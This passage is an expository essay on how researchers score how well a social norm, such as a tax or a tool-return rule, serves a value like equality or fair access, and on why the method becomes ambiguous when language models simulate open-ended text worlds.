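# Estimating how well a norm serves a value from simulated paths in open-ended environments

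## How the alignment of a norm with a value is calculated in a closed world

Some artificial intelligence researchers score a rule by choosing a standard, such as equality, and measuring how much better or worse the world gets by that standard at each step while the rule is in force. They developed this method for small formal worlds that a few numbers describe completely. Can anyone still estimate such a score when each state of the world is described in prose and a language model writes what happens next?

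The method comes from the study of multi-agent systems, the branch of AI that deals with many programs or people acting in a shared environment. A *norm* is a rule, such as a speed limit or a tax, that forbids, requires or permits actions, or changes what they lead to. A *value* is a standard, such as equality or safety, by which one state of the world is better than another. A country that prizes equality may levy a tax, but whether the tax makes people more equal is a question of fact. Studying rules is useful even when the concern is how AI systems behave, because whoever runs a platform can set its rules. Montes and Sierra (2022) point out in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* that the operator often has no access to the inner workings of the agents on the platform.

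### States, paths and scores

Later work builds on definitions from *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), a paper that goes back to 2019. They treat values as standards that refer to desirable goals, following Shalom Schwartz, and assume that a value's worth shows in the outcomes of the actions that accord with it. Because of the second assumption, judging a norm comes down to looking at the states that follow once it applies.

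They describe a world by its possible states $S$, the actions $A$ that people can take in it, and its *transitions* $T \subseteq S \times A \times S$. Each transition leads from one state to another through an action. A *path* is a chain of transitions in which each one starts where the last one ended. The world is closed, meaning that its state variables and actions are fixed in advance.

A *preference score* represents a value in the calculation. For an agent $\alpha$ and a value $v$, the score $\mathsf{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s, s')$ is a number from −1 to 1. It is positive if $\alpha$ prefers the later state $s'$ to the earlier state $s$ with respect to $v$, negative if $\alpha$ prefers $s$, and 0 if $\alpha$ prefers neither. The score depends on the agent, so two people who both care about equality may score the same change differently.

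A norm changes the transitions between states. Sierra and colleagues give the example of someone with savings of 1,000 who receives a salary of 2,000 and moves to a state with 3,000. Under a norm that taxes income at 20%, the same action leads to a state with 2,600. Applying the norm to every transition produces the *normative world*, which may contain states never reached in the original world.

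The *alignment degree* of a norm $n$ with a value $v$ is then the average preference score over all transitions on all paths of the normative world:

$$\mathsf{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\text{length}(p)} \mathsf{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(p_I[d],\, p_F[d])}{\sum_{p}\text{length}(p)}$$

Here $p$ runs over the paths, and $p_I[d]$ and $p_F[d]$ are the first and last states of the $d$-th transition on path $p$. For simplicity, Sierra and colleagues give every path and every transition equal weight, though they admit this is untrue of real worlds.

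Nobody can list all the paths except in tiny cases. Two players with two moves each have four joint moves per round, so ten rounds from one starting state already give $4^{10}$, or just over a million, paths. Sierra and colleagues therefore draw $x$ paths at random, each with the same number of transitions $l$ (the *horizon*, a choice that can itself change the result), and compute

$$\mathsf{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v} \approx \frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{l} \mathsf{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(p_I[d],\, p_F[d])}{x \cdot l}$$

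with the outer sum now over the sampled paths only. To compare two norms they subtract: the *relative alignment* of $n_1$ with respect to $n_2$ is the alignment degree of $n_1$ minus that of $n_2$, and a positive result favours $n_1$.

Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restate the measure for Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. They average within each path first and then across paths. This matches the original formula when all paths have the same length, but can give a different result when they don't. For example, if one path has a single transition scoring 1 and another has three transitions scoring 0, the original formula gives 0.25 and theirs gives 0.5. They apply their formula to a self-driving car whose states are safe, unsafe and accident. The norm "always drive slow" gets an alignment degree of 0 with safety, and "drive fast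 when safe" gets about −0.22.

The ranking is sensible, but the score of 0 is easy to misread. Under the first norm the car always stays safe, so no transition makes things better or worse. A car that always stayed in the accident state would also get 0, because the alignment degree averages changes and does not measure how good the world was to begin with.

### The prisoner's dilemma with taxes

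Sierra and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other gains nothing. The state of the world is a pair $(a, b)$, the total gains of players $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so far.

The norms are three tax regimes: no tax ($n_0$), an incremental tax ($n_1$) that takes nothing from gains of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9, and a fixed tax ($n_2$) of one third of every gain. What the players keep after each kind of round is this:

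| Round | $n_0$, no tax | $n_1$, incremental | $n_2$, one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| One defects alone | 9 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Both defect | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

For the value of equality, the plainest score compares the gap between the players, as a share of the larger total, before and after the round:

$$\mathsf{Prf}(s,s') = \frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)} - \frac{|a'-b'|}{\max(a',b')}$$

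Suppose both players have 6, so the gap is 0, and then $\alpha$ defects while $\beta$ cooperates. With no tax, the new state is (15, 6), the gap is 9/15, and the score is −0.6. Under the incremental tax, the state is (10, 6) and the score is −0.4. Under the one-third tax, the state is (12, 6) and the score is −0.5. The round reduces equality under all three norms, but least under the incremental tax.

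That formula is one reading of equality out of four that Sierra and colleagues try. The second is supposed to prefer more equal states only if $\alpha$'s own gain is not lower, and the third to prefer more gain for $\alpha$ only if equality is not lower. The fourth is $\alpha$'s own gain, equality or no equality:

$$\text{second: } \left(1-\frac{|b'-a'|}{\max(a',b')}\right)\cdot\frac{a'-a}{\max(a',a)}$$

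$$\text{third: } \frac{a'-a}{2\max(a',a)} - \frac{b'-b}{2\max(b',b)} \qquad \text{fourth: } \frac{a'-a}{\max(a',a)}$$

Put the same round through all four and the scores come out as follows.

| Reading of equality | $n_0$ | $n_1$ | $n_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | −0.60 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Equality, if my gain is not lower | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| My gain, if equality is not lower | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
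| My gain regardless | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The middle two rows do not match their descriptions. The second formula never gives a negative score in this game, however much equality is lost, because totals never shrink. The third is meant to favour gain only where equality does not suffer, yet it gives 0.30 to a round that took the players from perfect equality to 15 against 6. These slips in a toy example do not affect the definition of the alignment degree, but they show how easily a formula can fail to capture the value it is meant to represent, even in a world described by two numbers.

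Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 paths of 10 rounds for the full calculation. Players chose at random from their allowed moves, and the runs differed in whether a player could use both moves or only one. In the results table, ">" means "better aligned than" and "=" means "equally aligned".

| Behaviour | Strict equality | Equality, if my gain is not lower | My gain, if equality is not lower | My gain regardless |
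|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ cooperates, $\beta$ random | $n_1 > n_0 = n_2$ | all level | all level | $n_0 > n_2 > n_1$ |
| $\alpha$ defects, $\beta$ random | $n_1 > n_0 = n_2$ | all level | all level | $n_0 = n_1$; sign before $n_2$ misprinted |
| $\alpha$ random, $\beta$ cooperates | $n_1 > n_0 = n_2$ | all level | all level | all level |
| $\alpha$ random, $\beta$ defects | $n_1 > n_0 = n_2$ | $n_1 > n_0 = n_2$ | $n_1 > n_0 = n_2$ | $n_0 = n_1 > n_2$ |
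| Both random | all level | all level | all level | all level |

In the first row, the preferred norm depends on the definition, with the incremental tax ranking first under strict equality and last under own gain. The ranking depends just as much on how the players behave. The second and third definitions distinguish between the norms only when $\beta$ always defects. When both players choose freely at random, no norm is preferred under any definition, and the incremental tax loses its lead under strict equality.

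The first cell can be checked by hand. Each transition's strict-equality score is the gap before it minus the gap after it, so the scores along a path sum to the gap at the start minus the gap at the end. This check starts both players from nothing and treats the gap there as zero, since the formula is undefined at that point. Player $\alpha$ cooperates ten times, and $\beta$ cooperates five times and defects five times. With no tax they end with 30 and 75, a gap of 0.60 and an average score of −0.060 per transition. The one-third tax shrinks both totals by the same factor, to 20 and 50, so the gap and the average are unchanged. The incremental tax leaves 15 and 35, a gap of 0.57 and an average of −0.057. These averages reproduce the published order. In the single round worked earlier, $n_0$ and $n_2$ differed only because both players entered it with an untaxed 6.

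The margin, though, is 0.003. For the last row, where both players are random, Sierra and colleagues explain the tie by saying that random play leads to an egalitarian society, in which no norm increases inequality. That is true of the players' expected totals, but the score is calculated on each path, and on most paths one player ends up ahead by chance. On a path where $\alpha$ defects alone four times and $\beta$ twice, with two rounds of mutual cooperation and two of mutual defection, the players end with 54 and 36 under no tax and 28 and 20 under the incremental tax. The resulting averages are −0.033 and −0.029, a slightly larger margin than the one behind a strict preference in the first row. Sierra and colleagues print rankings without the scores and give no rule for when two norms count as level, so it is hard to know how meaningful the ties are.

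The other weakness is how the players behave. Sierra and colleagues assume that norms work by inducing behaviour through incentives, yet the players in these runs choose at random and ignore how much they would keep. The incremental tax cuts the reward for defecting alone from 9 to 4, and a real player might well respond to that. Sierra and colleagues set strategy aside because it is not the focus of the paper. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but it means the table ranks taxes that move money without changing how the players behave.

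### Scoring only the last state

The second main version of the measure drops the journey and keeps the destination. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, introduced it by taking the position of an outside examiner, such as a tax authority, who can see the whole society and cares where it ends up. Montes and Sierra developed it fully a year later. A value becomes a function $f_v$ that grades a single state from −1 to 1, and the alignment of a set of norms $N$ is the expected grade of the final state:

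$$\mathsf{Algn}_{N,v} = \mathbb{E}\left[f_v(\text{out}(P_N))\right]$$

where $P_N$ is a random path under the norms and $\text{out}$ picks out its last state.

This *end-state measure* ranks norms identically to the alignment degree when each preference score is the grade of the later state minus the grade of the earlier one, provided the starting state and horizon are the same. The intermediate grades then cancel along each path, as they did for strict equality, and the alignment degree equals the change in grade from start to finish divided by the number of transitions. The rankings can differ when the score is not a difference of grades, as with the other three readings of equality. A single value also means something different on each measure, since a society that starts out equal and never changes gets a high mark on the end-state measure and 0 on the alignment degree.

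The society that Montes and Sierra built has 200 agents, 10 of whom are tax evaders. Each agent starts with wealth drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, and the agents fall into five groups of 40 from poorest to richest. Four norms govern each transition:

- a tax rate for each wealth group, charged on wealth;
- the share of the common fund that each group gets back;
- the probability of catching an evader, capped at one half;
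- the extra fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax, up to everything the evader owns.

Between collection and redistribution the fund grows by 5%. Honest agents always pay and evaders always try not to.

Equality is $1 - 2G$, where $G$ is the Gini index of inequality, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when inequality is total. Fairness is twice the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group, minus 1, so it ranges from −1 when none of the ten evaders are in that group to 1 when all of them are.

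Montes and Sierra estimated each alignment from 500 paths of 10 transitions. As a baseline they used norms with no taxes or fines, which leave the society exactly as it began. These scored 0.34 on equality and −0.59 on fairness, about what we would expect, since a uniform spread of wealth has a Gini index of one third and a fifth of the evaders would be in the poorest fifth of the population by chance. They then used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly breeds better candidates from good ones, to find the tax rates, shares, catch probability and fine that scored highest. They ran it for each value alone, for a combined score that is essentially the product of the two, and for the lower of the two alignments.

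| Norms tuned for | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

An equality score of 0.95 means a Gini index of 0.025, which is almost no inequality. The norms that achieve it take between 20% and 35% of wealth from every group at every transition and redistribute the fund roughly evenly. They are also lax on evaders. Their fairness score of −0.28 means that only about 36% of evaders finish in the poorest group, and Montes and Sierra note that some end up among the richest.

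The fairness norms take 1% from the poorest group and return 2% of the fund to it, so that an evader who lands there cannot leave. They take 72% and 66% from the two richest groups, where uncaught evaders accumulate, and send the largest share of the fund to the middle. Many honest agents also lose heavily, but the fairness formula does not count their losses. Even when fairness is at its maximum of 1, the poorest group has 40 places and only 10 evaders, so it also holds 30 people who paid their taxes.

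Montes and Sierra also measure how much each of the four norms contributes, using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what a norm adds over every possible order of adding the norms. The tax rates account for 0.50 of the 0.61 by which the equality norms beat the baseline. The four scores in the bottom rows are not proven maxima, because the search is a heuristic and may stop above a threshold of 0.9.

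Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) extended the same society in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*. They gave different values to different wealth groups and to the government, used four evolutionary algorithms to tune the same four norms for up to five values at once, and had the agents vote among the resulting compromises.

### What the arithmetic depends on

Each generation of Montes and Sierra's search simulates 500 paths of 10 transitions for each of 100 candidate sets of norms, or half a million transitions. They allowed up to 500 generations, for a maximum of 250 million transitions. An ordinary program can handle that many because a transition in the tax society takes only a few lines of arithmetic, which multiply each agent's wealth by a rate, draw a random number for each evader, add 5% and divide the fund. The modeller wrote those rules, so the next state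 they produce is correct by definition.

The variables are also fixed before the simulation runs. A state consists only of the wealth and group number of each of the 200 agents, so no interpretation is needed to tell whether two states differ, or by how much. Montes and Sierra name the "discrete and finite nature" of the models as the most obvious limitation of the method. Barez and Torr concede that listing the paths of a large world is infeasible and that their version has not been tested empirically.

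The last requirement, a formula for the value, takes the most judgement. Sierra and colleagues say that preference scores must depend on how far each state satisfies the properties relevant to the value, but they leave the general form of that dependence to future work. Montes and Sierra say their approach cannot work with a value until someone has turned it into a function of the state. A function written for one world also does not carry over to the next. In their example, equality in tax policy may mean redistributing wealth, while equality at home may mean an even split of the chores, for which a Gini index is of no use.

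*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) begins to loosen this requirement by learning a scoring function for each value instead of writing one down. Its algorithm asks agents which of two paths accords better with a given value and fits the function to their answers, assuming that people in one society nearly agree about what each value means. The paths still run through a Markov decision process.

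## Which paths count, and how much, when states are written text

The alignment degree is an average over paths, so computing it requires a set of paths and a weight for each. The prisoner's dilemma provides both because its moves are fixed in advance. When a state is a paragraph of prose and an action is anything a person might do next, there is no list of paths to draw from. Counting every path equally then has no definite meaning, and the weights have to come from somewhere else.

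### Open-ended, infinite and partly hidden worlds

An average over random paths can be well defined even when there are too many paths to list. In the tax society of Montes and Sierra, an agent's wealth can be any non-negative number, so there are infinitely many possible states. The average is still well defined because their method requires a fixed set of variables and the rules determine how to draw a path.

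Sierra and colleagues make the same demand when they assume a "fixed ontology" (a settled list of the kinds of thing the world contains) and a single explicit state shared by all agents. An open-ended environment has no such list. An account of a borrowed drill might mention the weather, an old quarrel or a cousin who has never come up before, and any of these might matter at the next step.

Written states also leave things out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who trained language models to predict what happens next in text-based games and tasks, give the example of a closed drawer in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The room's description omits the drawer's contents, which matter as soon as someone opens it. ALFWorld is still a closed world, because its program records what is in every drawer. One could therefore count how often the drawer holds a mug and weight the outcomes to match. Li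 and colleagues instead gave their models the full starting description.

Li and colleagues classify WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and StableToolBench, a test of how well models use software tools, as both open-ended and partly hidden. Even in these environments, researchers can check each prediction against a recorded response, but a rule proposed for a real street has no such record until people live under it.

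### The tool cupboard

In an invented example, neighbours on a street share a tool cupboard. The norm is that a borrowed tool must be returned within three days. The value is fair access, meaning everyone who needs a tool has a reasonable chance of getting it. A state is a short written account, such as "Omar has had the drill since Monday, and Lena needs it on Saturday." An action might be Lena knocking on Omar's door, and the next state is an account of what follows.

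Suppose a judge gives +0.5 to the change if the borrower returns the tool and −0.5 if the borrower keeps it. With one path for each outcome, the average is 0. But some people who keep a tool have forgotten about it, and others refuse to give it up. If the accounts separate these two cases, the three outcomes score 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the average falls to −1/6, even though the borrowers' behavior hasn't changed.

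| Outcomes listed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Returned; kept | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 |
| Returned; forgot; refused | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.17 |
| Returned clean; returned dirty; returned by a friend; kept | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.25 |

With $r$ ways of describing a return and $k$ ways of describing a failure to return, the average is

$$0.5 \cdot \frac{r-k}{r+k}$$

which can come as close as you like to any number between −0.5 and 0.5. The result depends entirely on how many distinctions the writer happens to draw on each side.

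This need not cancel out when two norms are compared. Under a three-day rule, people will ask why a tool is late, so the accounts will naturally separate forgetting from refusing. Without a deadline, no tool is late, and the single entry "kept" will probably be enough. The averages are then −1/6 with the rule and 0 without it, so the relative alignment counts against the rule, however many more tools it brings back.

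Longer paths add another ambiguity, because giving every path equal weight can produce a different result from making every transition equally probable. Sierra and colleagues assume both, as do Barez and Torr. In the prisoner's dilemma the two assumptions give the same result, because every state has four possible successors. But if only one thing can happen after a neighbour returns a tool (it sits in the cupboard) and five things can happen after a neighbour keeps one, from a polite reminder to an argument, then five of the six two-step paths begin with a kept tool. If all paths count equally, the first step averages −1/3. If each available next step is equally probable, it averages 0.

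We can't avoid drawing up outcomes by counting every possible text equally. There are infinitely many texts, and the standard rules of probability require their probabilities to sum to 1. If each text had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, and if each had probability zero, the total would be zero. Capping the length makes the number of texts finite, but twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 can still form about $10^{94}$ strings, nearly all of them gibberish.

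If we keep only the sensible texts, outcomes that can be phrased in more ways get more weight. Li and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in TextWorld, a family of text adventure games. Several wordings can describe the same state, so requiring a word-for-word match understated the models' accuracy. Merging paraphrases would help, but somebody has to decide which texts describe the same situation, and we started with the question of whether "forgot" and "refused" do.

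### Equal weights and the principle of indifference

The *principle of indifference*, which philosophers of probability have debated for more than a century, holds that you should give alternatives equal probability if you know of no reason to favour one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921, though he was critical of it. The standard objection comes from paradoxes that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a simple version.

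A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. What is the chance that the next cube has sides of no more than half a foot? If we spread our uncertainty evenly over side length, the answer is 1/2. The same cubes have faces of no more than a quarter of a square foot, so an even spread over area gives 1/4. An even spread over volume gives 1/8. The answers differ only because we described the same event in different ways.

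The cupboard example has finitely many outcomes, so it is closer to a case from Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*. If we know nothing about an object, the chance that it is colourful seems to be 1/2. But if "colourful" means red, blue or green, or any mixture of these, each colour can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. Seven of them include at least one colour, so the chance is now 7/8.

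Halpern and Koller then show that any method of probabilistic inference is essentially no stronger than logical deduction if it ignores irrelevant information and its answers do not depend on the representation. For the colourful object, deduction shows only that the probability lies between 0 and 1. For the cupboard, it shows only that the average lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Getting a more informative number requires adding information, either as evidence about the street or as a choice of description.

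Defenders of the principle reply that it works well when the alternatives are clear. If a prize is behind one of three doors, you have a 1/3 chance of picking the right one, and hardly anyone would worry about redescribing the doors. As a compromise, Halpern and Koller suggest requiring the same answer only across a limited class of sensible redescriptions. One might want "colourful" and "red, blue or green" to give matching answers without demanding the same if "red" becomes "sparrow".

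In the cupboard example, the norm itself gives an obvious choice of outcomes, since each loan either complies or does not. Fixing these two outcomes in advance and weighting them equally removes the ambiguity, but the average is then always 0, because equal weights amount to assuming that half the tools come back. It would still be 0 if the neighbours added a fine for lateness or a reminder on the second day, so it gives no information about whether the norm works.

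Estimates in closed worlds also depend on how the world is described. If the prisoner's dilemma had two separate moves for defecting, with identical payoffs, players choosing at random would defect two thirds of the time instead of half. Sierra and colleagues print the list of moves, so a critic can see it and object, but in a text world the list is whatever distinctions the writer happened to draw.

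### Averaging within each path first

Paths through text also differ in length. One loan may end in a sentence and another in a feud. The within-path averaging of Barez and Torr treats these differently from the original formula:

$$D^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{d=1}^{|p|}\mathsf{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(p_I[d],\, p_F[d])$$

Here $P$ is the set of paths in the normative world and $|p|$ is the number of transitions in path $p$.

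Suppose that on one path Lena gets the drill the day she asks, in one transition that scores +1. On another path the drill stays out and the neighbours grow steadily more annoyed over nine transitions that score −0.1 each. The formula of Barez and Torr averages the path means, 1 and −0.1, to get 0.45, so the norm looks strongly beneficial. The original formula pools all ten transitions to get $(1 - 0.9)/10 = 0.01$, so the same norm looks almost neutral.

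Pooling gives the feud nine times the weight of the quick loan because it has nine times as many steps. Averaging within paths gives the two stories equal weight, which seems fairer if the question is how a typical loan turns out. But the number of steps depends partly on how the story is told. If a writer tells the whole feud in a single transition scoring −0.9, both formulas give 0.05. Both results change with the retelling, though the pooled one changes much less here, from 0.01 to 0.05. Cutting every path to the same number of steps makes the two formulas agree, but it does not settle how much happens in a step.

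The car example shows that equal weights can also discard information the modeller already has. Barez and Torr list three transition probabilities. A safe car that drives slowly stays safe with probability 0.9, a safe car that drives fast becomes unsafe with probability 0.8, and an unsafe car that drives fast has an accident with probability 0.6. The formula uses none of these numbers because it counts every path equally. Barez and Torr suggest path probabilities as a later extension.

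It is hard to tell where the paper's figure of about −0.22 for "drive fast when safe" comes from. The paper scores the change from safe to unsafe at −0.2 and from unsafe to accident at −0.4, and mentions four paths without listing them. Path averages of 0, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.3 would give −0.225, but a path can average −0.4 only if the car is unsafe from the start.

We can redo the calculation with the probabilities if we assume that the car starts safe, drives fast twice, and stays as it is whenever the listed change does not happen.

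| Path | Probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe, safe | 0.04 | 0 |
| Safe, safe, unsafe | 0.16 | −0.1 |
| Safe, unsafe, unsafe | 0.32 | −0.1 |
| Safe, unsafe, accident | 0.48 | −0.3 |

Weighting the four paths equally gives −0.125, and weighting them by probability gives about −0.19. Equal weighting understates the harm because the path that ends in an accident is the most likely.

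The score of 0 for "always drive slow" has a similar gap. It assumes that the slow car always stays safe, although the listed probability of staying safe is 0.9. If the car becomes unsafe the other tenth of the time, the first step of slow driving scores −0.02 on average, against −0.16 for fast driving. Slow driving still scores higher, so the ranking of the norms stays the same, but the scores themselves change.

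To weight the paths, we also need to know how the driver behaves in states the norm does not cover, which we cannot get from transition probabilities. "Drive fast when safe" does not specify what the car should do once it is unsafe. The calculation above assumed that it keeps driving fast. If it slowed down instead, it would do better or worse depending on a transition that Barez and Torr do not list.

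### Real frequencies

A path's probability breaks down into parts. For a path that starts in state $s_0$ and passes through actions $a_1, \ldots, a_l$ and states $s_1, \ldots, s_l$, the weight is

$$w(p) = P(s_0)\prod_{d=1}^{l}\pi(a_d \mid s_{d-1})\; T(s_d \mid s_{d-1}, a_d)$$

where $P$ is the chance of each starting situation, $\pi$ is the chance that people choose a given action, and $T$ is the chance that the action leads to a given next state. The alignment degree is then the sum of each path's average score times its weight. Sierra and colleagues give two reasons why equal weights are untrue of real worlds, and they match the last two terms: some states are easier to reach than others under a given norm, and people do not choose their actions with equal probability.

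The most natural source for these numbers is how often each outcome actually happens. Suppose a log shows that neighbours return 70% of tools on time, forget 20% and refuse to return 10%. With the earlier scores, the average is $0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. Merging "forgot" and "refused" into "kept" doesn't change the average, because their frequencies add up to the same 30%. Real frequencies also let us settle questions that we can't settle by reasoning in advance. Physicists count the arrangements of particles in different ways, each with its own equally likely cases, and only experiment could show which way fits which particles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one way fits photons, another fits electrons and a third fits no known particle.

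Frequencies fix the counting, but they cannot supply details that the judge cares about and the description leaves out. If the judge scores forgetting at −0.2 and refusing at −0.8, the average for the same log is 0.23. Someone who reads only "kept" would have to score it at −0.4 to get the same result, and that requires knowing what share of the keepers had merely forgotten.

With little data, the list of outcomes matters too. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed estimating the chance of an outcome seen $s_j$ times in $s$ trials, out of $k$ possible outcomes, as

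$$\frac{s_j + \lambda/k}{s+\lambda}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives more influence to equal weights and less to the evidence. With $\lambda = 2$ and no loans on record, the average score is 0 with two outcomes and −1/6 with three, as before. After ten loans, seven of them returned, it is 0.17 with two outcomes and 0.14 with three. So even ten observations remove most of the disagreement.

The serious objection is that the data usually do not exist. People want to evaluate a norm before they adopt it, and a log from before the three-day rule records how people behave without it. A log from another street helps somewhat if the street is similar enough. Richly described situations also rarely occur twice. To estimate how often Omar returns the drill when Lena needs it for Saturday, we have to group that situation with others like it, and how we group them again depends on how we describe them.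 Where good data do exist, the estimate describes a real population over the period of the log, which is what most people would want.

### A stated behaviour model

Another option is to write down an assumption about how people act. Montes and Sierra do this by fixing who evades in the tax society, and they call the number of evaders an arbitrary choice. Anyone can then see the assumption, change it and rerun the calculation. This is very useful because the ranking of the taxes shifted so far in the prisoner's dilemma when the players' allowed moves changed.

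Suppose each borrower in the cupboard example returns the tool on time with probability $q$. The average score is $0.5q - 0.5(1-q) = q - 0.5$. If people return tools on time 60% of the time without the rule and 80% of the time with it, the relative alignment of the rule is 0.2. This is exactly the difference between the two rates the modeller assumed, so the calculation adds no new information.

A behaviour model contributes more when consequences build up over several steps. In the tax society, evaders end up among the richest under some norms, a result that comes from the simulation and that nobody assumed. In the street example, one might assume only how forgetful people are and how they respond to a reminder, then see whether the drill reaches those who ask for it last.

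A behaviour model needs a list of actions, and in an open-ended environment no list is complete. "Return, forget or refuse" leaves out the borrower who lends the drill to a cousin, and adding that action would still leave out others. The model also supplies only $\pi$, so the chance that the drill breaks, or that anyone notices it is gone, has to come from elsewhere. The resulting number describes what the norm would do if people behaved as assumed, so a careful modeller would report it for several assumptions.

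### The simulator's own distribution

A language model needs no list of actions or outcomes. It assigns a probability to every text it could write, so repeatedly sampling what happens next draws situations according to those probabilities. The samples can include the cousin even if nobody thought of him beforehand. Unlike equal weighting, this method gives the same total probability to the texts in which Omar keeps the drill whether or not anyone divides them into forgetting and refusing.

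But these are probabilities of texts, which may differ from the probabilities of the events they describe. Refusals make better stories than returns, so a model trained on stories might write too many refusals. Experiments are needed to test whether language models sample outcomes at realistic rates.

The wording of a state also affects the result through the prompt. "Omar has had the drill since Monday" and "Omar still hasn't brought the drill back" can report the same fact, but the second makes a quarrel more likely. Wording affects people too, as Halpern and Koller note, citing Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on how answers change with the framing of a question. The advantage of a simulator is that one can try several wordings and measure how much the result changes.

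A simulator's accuracy also depends on which agents' behaviour it was trained on. Li and colleagues tested this with a language-model simulator of SciWorld, a program that simulates a science laboratory. They had AI agents choose actions in the simulator, replayed those actions in SciWorld itself, and divided the success rate by the rate the agents achieved when working in SciWorld directly. For the agent GPT-4o-mini, this ratio was 0.49 when the simulator was trained on 4,000 runs by the stronger GPT-4o, and 0.81 when it was trained on 4,000 runs by four different agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini.

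The gain was uneven. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four agents in the mixture, the figure fell from 0.87 to 0.75. GPT-4o-mini succeeded at only about 13% of the tasks in the real program, so a few tasks could change its ratio a lot. Still, the same thing could happen on the street. A simulator trained mostly on considerate borrowers may predict careless ones poorly, and they are the people the rule is for.

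Real information can bring the simulator closer to the real environment. In WebShop, the same ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100% when Li and colleagues started the simulated runs from real search results. The equivalent for the cupboard would be to put last month's loans in the prompt. These experiments all tested whether actions that worked in the simulator or the real environment also worked in the other. A weighted average needs the simulator to produce each outcome as often as the real environment does, which none of them tested.

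An alignment degree computed this way describes one model with one prompt. If it is 0.1 higher with the three-day rule than without it, then the model's continuations under the rule improve fair access by 0.1 more per step, as scored by one judge. To apply that result to the real neighbours, we would need evidence that the simulated street resembles theirs.

### Three numbers for one cupboard

Suppose the neighbours' log shows 70 returns in 100 loans. A modeller assumes that borrowers forget one time in ten and never refuse, and a simulator writes 200 continuations, of which 90 end in a return. If a return scores 0.5 and a failure to return scores −0.5, the same norm gets a different alignment degree from each source.

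| Source of the weights | Share returned | Alignment degree | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of loans | 70% | 0.20 | These neighbours, during the period of the log |
| Stated behaviour model | 90% | 0.40 | Any street whose people forget at the assumed rate |
| Simulator | 45% | −0.05 | What this model writes after this prompt |

Each of these is calculated correctly, but their average would not measure anything in particular. A modeller could instead combine the sources by stating how forgetful and stubborn each neighbour is, letting the language model write what follows from each action, and using the log to check the overall rate of returns. The result would depend on the stated characters and on the model's $T$, and someone who distrusted it could vary one while holding the other fixed.

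Weights can also express how much an outcome matters. Sierra and colleagues suggest giving more weight to important states, or to the distant future. It is cleaner to keep each path's weight equal to its probability, which can be checked against a log, and let the judge's score reflect how bad the outcome is. If a borrowed saw injures someone, which is rare but terrible, the judge would score that path −1 and its weight would not change. But the score cannot go below −1, so if the judge already gives −0.5 to a tool that comes back late, an injury can count for only twice as much.

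## What it means to apply a norm in a text world

The three-day rule is a sentence on a cupboard door, and it has no effect on a simulation until someone decides how to build it in. The two main accounts of the alignment degree differ on how to do this.

### Removing transitions or changing outcomes

According to Montes and Sierra, a set of norms $N$ restricts the world's transitions to a subset, $T^N \subseteq T$. Sierra and colleagues also allow a norm to change what an action leads to, so applying it may create new states, as the salary tax did.

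The accounts differ mainly in what the world allows before any norm applies. Montes and Sierra let unregulated agents exchange money however they like, so a step in which everyone pays into a fund and gets a share back is already possible, and the tax rules only exclude the alternatives. The exception is the fund's 5% growth at each step, which no exchange among the agents could produce. In the salary example, payday has only one result in the untaxed world, so the tax norm has to add the taxed result.

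A text world can fit either account. Anyone could write "Omar pays five euros into the street fund because the drill is late" about a street with no rule, so in that sense the three-day rule adds nothing. But this would hardly ever happen on such a street, so paths that include it get little weight. A norm may change $\pi$, the chance that people choose each action, or $T$, the chance of each next state, or both. Excluding an action sets its $\pi$ to zero, and taxing a salary changes $T$.

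This also separates the transitions a norm permits from the transitions that happen under it. The three-day rule permits Omar to return the drill after ten minutes, which he probably won't do, and forbids him to keep it for a week, which he might do anyway. Sierra and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that only events the system admits and actions that comply with its rules can change the state, so violations never enter the average. In the tax society of Montes and Sierra, an evader who escapes detection keeps money owed under the tax norm, and the simulation counts that step like any other. Their $T^N$ therefore contains forbidden transitions, even though they describe it in terms of restriction. To know what a norm does to a street, we need the transitions that happen, because an average over the permitted ones describes a street where everyone obeys.

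### Blocked, punished and announced norms

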